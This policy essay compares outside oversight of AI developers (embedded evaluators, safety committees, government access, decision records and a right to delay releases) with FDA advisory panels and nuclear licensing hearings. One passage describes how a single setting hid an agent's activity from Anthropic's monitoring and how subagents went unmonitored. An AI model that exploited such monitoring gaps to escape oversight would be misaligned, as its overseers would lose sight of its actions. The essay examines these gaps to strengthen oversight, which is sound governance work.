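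A developer could still adopt the public vote. Before a release, an outside panel could read the internal safety reports, vote on whether the safeguards were sufficient and publish its reasons, with dangerous details removed. The FDA's record suggests that someone other than the developer should decide when the panel meets and what it votes on. The panel should also vote again if the developer changes the model in response to its objections.

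The NRC's test for contentions would help prevent a right to object from producing endless frivolous complaints. In the imagined release of a model that can attack hospital software, the panel's objection that the developer had tested its filters only in English would qualify, because it is specific, matters to the decision, and could be disputed with evidence. A general fear of AI would not qualify. However, the test would be fair only if somebody on the objectors' side had access to the evidence. An objector to a reactor can read most of the application, but a hospital that has never seen a developer's safety reports would struggle to write an admissible contention.

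The NRC's test for standing is much harder to copy. A reactor mainly endangers people who live nearby, while a model that helps criminals attack hospitals could harm patients almost anywhere. A rule that gave standing to everyone at risk would therefore give it to nearly the whole public. Legislators could instead name organisations that are allowed to object on others' behalf, such as hospital associations or consumer groups.

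Time is the other obstacle. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so an 11-month hearing could outlast several generations of models. But a hearing can be shorter if it asks a narrower question. The board at Byron asked whether the people who had examined the welds were competent, instead of examining every weld itself. An AI panel could similarly ask whether a developer's tests would have revealed the danger they were looking for. METR raised that kind of objection in May 2026, when it criticised the survey behind one of Anthropic's risk reports.

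### The two systems in five facts

| Question | FDA advisory committees | Objectors in NRC hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays them? | The FDA appoints the members and pays for the meetings. | Nobody appoints them, and they generally pay for their own lawyers and experts. |
| What can they see? | Trial results and analysis from the company and the FDA's reviewers. | The public parts of the application and, once admitted, documents that the other parties must disclose. |
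| What may they publish? | The committee debates and votes in public, with rare exceptions. | Their objections and evidence, apart from protected information. |
| What must happen when they object? | The FDA considers the advice but can approve the drug anyway. | A board must rule on an admitted contention and can refuse the licence. |
| What has changed as a result? | The FDA's decisions matched 88% of votes, but how many it would have made anyway is unknown. It approved aducanumab against the committee's advice. | Byron's owner waited nine months for approval and had to prove that its inspectors were competent. No full count of results exists. |

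## What the outside bodies did, and what gave them influence

| Body | Level of standing | Best documented effect | Clearest defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Apollo at Anthropic | 1 | Anthropic fixed faults in its monitoring, one of them within a day. | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without asking Apollo to test the final version. |
| Outside evaluators at OpenAI | 1 | OpenAI says it patched the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found. | OpenAI reportedly changed the tone and emphasis of their report on the Hugging Face attack. |
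| OpenAI's safety committee | 5 | It formally requested two delays, according to its chair. | None known, though it did not prevent the tests that led to the attack. |
| Anthropic's trust | 0 for a single release | None known. | None known. |
| US government | Close to 3, or 5 with export controls | Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and brought it back with tighter safeguards. | The access it planned to request shrank from 90 days to about 30, reportedly after executives objected. |
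| EU scientific panel | 4 | It added questions to the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. | None known. No alert has become public. |
| Meta's Oversight Board | 5 for a post, 2 for a rule | Meta began to allow an Iranian protest slogan. | Meta rewrote its moderation rules in January 2025 without consulting the board. |
| Axon's ethics board | 1 | Axon kept face recognition off its body cameras for about six years. | Axon announced a school drone weeks after the board had voted against a smaller trial. |
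| FDA advisory committees | About 1 | None that researchers can separate from the FDA's own judgement. | The FDA approved aducanumab although no member had voted yes. |
| Objectors to nuclear licences | 4 once admitted | Byron's owner waited nine months and had to prove that its inspectors were competent. | A licensing board rejected every objection to a nuclear waste store in New Mexico. |

An outside body's standing only partly explains its influence. Anthropic could not refuse an export-control order, and Byron's owner could not open its plant without a licence. But Axon's board kept a product off the market for years using only published advice. OpenAI's committee has the same level of standing as the government, yet most of the evidence for its influence comes from its chair's testimony. The table also leaves out anything that stayed private, such as a launch that a developer dropped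 after an evaluator raised concerns.

### Access, standing and freedom to publish

These bodies found faults, checked claims, made decision-makers give reasons, voiced affected people's objections, warned the public or the authorities, and left a record. A body needs access, but not standing, to find faults and check claims. It needs standing to make decision-makers give reasons and to ensure that somebody considers affected people's objections. Warnings and records depend mostly on the freedom to publish.

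METR's pilot at Anthropic illustrates how much access matters for finding faults. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring covered only activity that its software labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity and hid it from the monitoring. METR thought some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Another bug left subagents, the helpers an agent starts for parts of a task, unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours after METR identified it. METR had no right to demand the repair, but it didn't need one because Anthropic had good reason to want working monitors.

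Access also has to last long enough. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before release, but SecureBio got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time available. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary. A right to delay the release would have let SecureBio ask for the other 16, so standing can improve even the functions that don't strictly require it.

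Outside bodies need to see the evidence behind a claim to check it. METR could show that Anthropic's public report understated the company's private estimate of its research speed-up only because it had read both versions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists three main functions for outside assessments: confirming that a developer's own assessments are sound, testing their robustness with independent methods, and supplementing them. All three amount to finding faults or checking claims, and a developer could welcome such assessments without being obliged to respond to the findings.

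How far a reader can rely on such a check is a separate question from the checker's power. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe it:

- At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly speak about a particular system. The authors recommend AAL-1, the best current practice when they wrote in January 2026, as a baseline for frontier AI.
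- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

No auditor can yet offer that last guarantee. Even an auditor who could would still be at level 1 on the scale of standing if the developer were free to ignore the result. An objector to a reactor, by contrast, can have a right to a ruling but little evidence. The Illinois audits will improve assurance more than standing. They will cover developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which will also have to publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

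An outside body can force a developer to give reasons only if it has a right to them. Meta's Oversight Board has such a right, because Meta has to respond to its recommendations within 60 days. Anthropic's McCandlish publicly answered METR's complaint about redactions, but METR could not have made him do so.

The evaluators at AI developers do the least to voice the objections of people at risk. Developers chose them for technical skill, and they have no procedure for hearing from a nurse or patient. The older systems do somewhat better, since members of the public can often speak at FDA meetings and people near a reactor can seek a hearing. The EU's AI Act provides for an advisory forum that includes civil society, but the Commission was slow to set it up. Applications closed in September 2025, and in April 2026 a group of organisations complained about the delay and lack of information,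 according to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*.

Access can make it harder for evaluators to give a warning because it usually comes with a confidentiality agreement. An evaluator inside OpenAI may know exactly what is wrong with a model but have to wait for redactions before speaking. Outside campaigners don't face that delay, but they have little to report. Charnock and colleagues want contracts to preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights, so that an evaluator who sees a serious danger can report it to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer.

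A record may become useful only years later. Axon's board published its reasons for opposing face recognition in 2019, so critics of the 2025 trial could ask whether anyone had checked that those reasons no longer applied. Records may also help legislators. In a reply to *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a critique of the field, one reader claimed that evaluators' work had often been instrumental in getting regulations passed. The reader offered little proof, but if the claim is right, evaluators may have had more influence through the law than through any conversation with a developer.

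### Co-optation

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the classic account of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The Tennessee Valley Authority was a US federal agency created in 1933 to build dams, produce electricity and fertiliser, and develop a poor region. Its leaders promised to work through local institutions instead of ruling from Washington. In practice, they left much of the farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which were allied with an organisation of better-off farmers.

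Selznick found two processes. Ordinary farmers joined local associations that helped carry out the programme, but they gained little say over policy. He called this formal co-optation, because the agency shared the public appearance of authority but not much of the power. The colleges and their allies had political strength of their own, and the agency gave way to them on substance. For example, it took their side against other federal agencies and gave up a policy of keeping a wide strip of land around its reservoirs publicly owned. Selznick called this informal co-optation, and it changed the agency at least as much as it changed the outsiders.

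Co-optation in the ordinary sense makes critics milder, and the public evidence mostly suggests that this hasn't happened to developers' critics. METR contradicted Anthropic's account of its own research speed after months of cooperation, SecureBio disclosed how little time OpenAI had given it, and nine members of Axon's board resigned. Still, the conditions for co-optation exist. NPR reported that METR has disclosed that its access to companies' models gives it an incentive to keep relations "cordial", that it works in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with such staff. Evaluators could also soften a finding before anyone outside saw a draft, and published reports wouldn't reveal it.

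Selznick's distinction between the two processes fits the cases better. Evaluators without power of their own received desks, laptops and public recognition, but no say over releases. Developers did change their releases for the US government, which had power of its own. The closest parallel to the agricultural colleges may be the technology executives whose objections reportedly got Trump's order scaled back. They could offer the government the voluntary cooperation it wanted.

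### Appointed critics and sincere ones

The other explanation comes from psychology. To avoid groupthink, organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared three versions of this role with a dissenter who really disagreed. Groups that faced the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups that faced any version of the devil's advocate. One plausible reason is that people can dismiss an argument more easily when they know somebody was told to make it.

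This does not explain the defeats in the table, because the defeated critics were not role-playing. Apollo based its advice on its test results, and the members of Axon's board disagreed among themselves about the drone trial. The experiment also measured the quality of a group's thinking, but a developer's executives could think hard about an objection and still decide that the launch was worth more to them.

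The finding is more useful as a warning about how to design a panel. If a panel had to object to every release, engineers would soon see it as a devil's advocate and learn to ignore it. Its objections would carry more weight if it could also say that it had reviewed a release and had no objection. METR did roughly this in May 2026 when it rejected Anthropic's argument but agreed that the risk was very low.

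The history of the original devil's advocate, a Catholic official who argued against proposed saints, offers uncertain support for appointing critics. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that after the Church stripped the office of its power in 1983, John Paul II canonised more saints than his predecessors of the previous five centuries together. But John Paul II had weakened the office himself, and may have done so because he already wanted to canonise more saints.

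A simpler explanation fits more of the cases: decision-makers gave way when complying required little of them or when refusing would have had serious consequences. Fixing a monitoring bug required almost nothing of Anthropic, and restoring a post requires even less of Meta. Axon had no face-matching cameras on sale in 2019. Anthropic would have broken the law if it had refused to comply in the case of Fable 5, and Byron's owner would have been left with an idle plant. By contrast, complying would have required Meta to give up a new approach to moderation in January 2025, and Anthropic to reveal commercially sensitive details of its research. This pattern comes from a handful of well-known cases, so it is a hypothesis at best. It suggests that an outside body's success with small requests is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a request to delay its most important model.

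### When developers change their plans first

A critic's victories are a poor measure of its influence. For example, two developers might each plan 20 releases in a year, three of them reckless. Staff at the first developer fear their critic and drop the three reckless plans before the critic sees them, so it reviews the remaining 17 and objects to none. Staff at the second don't worry about their critic, which objects to all three reckless releases and manages to delay one. The second critic has one victory and the first has none, even though the first prevented all three reckless releases.

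When Meta restores a post, outsiders can compare its first decision with its second, but an AI company's initial decision about a release isn't public. OpenAI doesn't announce when it would have launched a model without outside scrutiny, so outsiders can't tell whether scrutiny changed its plan or the plan was always cautious.

Researchers could learn more by comparing dated launch plans from before the critic heard about the model with what the company did. They could also compare how the company handles subjects the critic can examine with how it handles those the critic can't. If Anthropic became more careful with the kinds of risk METR studies but not with others, that would suggest METR made the difference. Comparing Anthropic's releases before and after October 2026 would provide weaker evidence, because its models, its investors and the political climate were changing as well.

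Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop them. It is a better measure than the number of stops, because frequent stops may mean either that the supervisor is vigilant or that the company keeps proposing bad ideas. But this count of changed decisions would still miss plans that staff dropped before any challenge, and a company could inflate it by proposing something careless and then agreeing to improve it.

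### A letter from people with no recognised role

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Google DeepMind accusing it of breaking promises it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul the year before. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. Google had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published a safety document only weeks later. The company replied through the press that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

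The signatories were at level 0, since Google owed them nothing, yet they got a public reply, as METR later did from Anthropic. They didn't need access to show that the report was late, because anyone can compare its date with the launch date. But they couldn't show whether the model was dangerous, which would have required an evaluator's evidence.

People had already been using the model for five months, and no public evidence shows that Google changed a later release because of the letter. The letter may have made the company more careful about publishing on time, but customers, journalists and regulators were asking for the same thing.

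Unlike an evaluator, the signatories didn't depend on Google for access or funding, and they could help pass laws, which gave the company a reason to answer politely. The members of the House of Commons among them were elected, unlike METR or the members of the House of Lords, but not by the people in Kenya or Brazil whom a model might harm. An evaluator with evidence and a legislator with a mandate would be stronger critics together, but an evaluator's contract may prevent it from sharing what it knows.

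### Minimum conditions for evaluators

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. The Forum published an open letter on 18 September 2026, and more than 200 people had signed it by the time Transluce wrote its *Governance* page. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks developers to use independent evaluators who keep full editorial control, have no other significant commercial business with the developer, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. It also asks developers to embed several organisations with different expertise, let them say publicly where they disagree, and help them be open about their methods, access and terms.

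These conditions address real failures, such as the limits on disclosing redactions in the summer pilot at OpenAI. Several evaluators would also reduce the risk that a developer invites only critics who share its outlook.

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would evaluate its models from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to NPR, Accenture also has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. That probably puts Accenture in breach of the letter's condition on commercial business. Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work directly at first, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported the company's view that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government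 sources". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

Pooled funding has a precedent. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which grew into the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. An inspector paid by the whole association has less to fear from angering any one boiler owner. Because the members insure each other, they share the cost of an explosion and so have a reason to want strict inspections.

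The harder problem is getting developers to accept the conditions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Transluce itself later accepted restricted access at OpenAI. The forum's members could refuse poor terms together, but a developer could then turn to a consultancy that hadn't signed. Independence and openness would not have changed the outcome for Claude Opus 4, because Apollo's advice was already frank and Anthropic published it.

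### Somewhere to take a serious finding

Charnock and colleagues, in work led by the research organisation GovAI, want evaluators to be able to take a serious finding to a senior employee and then to the board. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, they would let evaluators go to a government body as a last step. METR's public report on its pilot at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for escalating findings, so METR apparently would have had no way to take the matter further if Anthropic had refused to fix the faults.

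Giving embedded evaluators a way to report to the board would have been most useful at OpenAI in June 2026. An evaluator who saw the suspicious activity that preceded the attack on Hugging Face would have had no power to act on it, but could have told the safety committee, which had that power and may never have heard about the activity.

It would have done less at Axon, where the managers who announced the school drone already knew that their board opposed even the smaller trial. At Anthropic, the trust would receive the evaluator's concern but has no known power over a particular release.

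The case for evaluators going to the government is stronger than Charnock and colleagues make it. A lightly redacted written report from an evaluator would have given officials a better basis for suspending Fable 5 and given Anthropic something specific to answer. But developers may stop inviting evaluators who can report them.

The paper doesn't say how serious a concern must be before it is escalated, or set a deadline for a response. If an evaluator raised a problem ten days before a launch and each person in the chain took a week to consider it, the model would be on sale before the board had read the report. Briefly pausing the launch while the concern is escalated would fix this, but it would give the evaluator some power to delay.

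### Decision records and a power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders at AI developers can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. They propose that a developer write a record before each important decision. It would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether the decision could be reversed, and what happened afterwards. The public would see a summary with the name of the person responsible. Objectors' names would stay with an outside supervisor, so that a junior engineer could object without risking her career.

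Such a record would have shown who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, whether the safety committee had asked for this, and what Anthropic's executives thought of Apollo's advice. Outsiders still can't answer these questions. It would also have supplied some of the missing first versions of launch plans, if staff had written it early enough. The authors warn that a company could log objections after the decision, which would show that somebody had listened but not that the objections could have changed anything. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the idea. Keeping a record would still take few resources, and one developer could start without waiting for its rivals.

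Their other main proposal is a supervisor inside each developer with the authority to halt a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability level, or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. All participating developers would pay into a common fund for the supervisors. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and the developer could not dismiss them.

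This would have applied to most of the failures at AI developers. But a power to stop can go unused. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. The power could also be used badly, as the government's unexplained suspension of Fable 5 suggests. Their paper lists rules against such misuse, including a fast right of appeal, limits on how long a stop can last, and published reasons whenever someone overrides the supervisor.

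A contract is also a weak basis for the power to stop a model. A developer could withdraw if the model being stopped had taken years to build, and one that signed alone would lose time to its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that the stops take effect only once enough developers have signed, and they expect that lasting oversight will need a law. A law would also make it clearer who gave the supervisor the right to delay a product that other people want.

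Based on these cases, decision records and a duty to answer look like the best first steps, because they address documented failures and don't give critics much power. Next, critics should have a way to reach a board that can stop a release. Whether critics should be able to delay a release themselves depends on how often they would be right.

### What a right to delay would have to achieve

Suppose 5% of releases have a serious flaw, and critics object to 60% of the flawed releases and 10% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 releases, 50 are flawed and 950 are sound, so the critics object correctly 30 times and mistakenly 95 times. Only 24% of their objections are right.

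If every objection causes a delay of the same cost, society pays for 125 delays and benefits from 30. The right to delay is worth having if the harm averted each time the critics are right is more than 125 ÷ 30, or about 4.2, times the cost of one delay. All these numbers are invented, but varying them shows which ones matter:

| Assumption | Correct objections | Mistaken objections | Share that are right | Harm averted must exceed |
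|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 95 | 24% | 4.2 times the cost |
| Critics object to only 2% of sound releases | 30 | 19 | 61% | 1.6 times the cost |
| Critics catch 90% of flawed releases | 45 | 95 | 32% | 3.1 times the cost |
| Only 1% of releases are flawed | 6 | 99 | 6% | 17.5 times the cost |

If a month's delay costs the developer and its potential customers $1 billion in total, then in the starting case, delaying a flawed model would have to avert about $4.2 billion of expected harm to be justified. A 2.1% chance of a $200 billion disaster would meet that threshold, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes losses on that scale. If the dangers are as large as developers say, a critic who is wrong three times out of four can therefore still be worth listening to.

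The averted harm counts only if somebody uses the delay to fix the flaw. If the developer does nothing during that month, the drawbacks of the delay are just as large and the benefit is very small. The sum also leaves out the 20 flawed models that the critics miss in the starting case, which might do more damage if people took the critics' silence as approval.

Reducing mistaken objections helps more in this example than catching more flaws. One way to reduce them is to require objections to be specific and supported, as the nuclear regulator does, and a shorter delay would make each mistake less harmful. But the rate of mistakes would also depend on the rules, because critics who could delay a release without any penalty might object more freely, and a rival might encourage them.

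How often critics are wrong also depends on the developer. Critics who get four days with a model will miss flaws they would have found in 20 days, and they may object to sound releases because they had no time to rule out a problem. A developer could therefore give critics poor access and then use their mistakes as a reason to deny them the right to delay a release.
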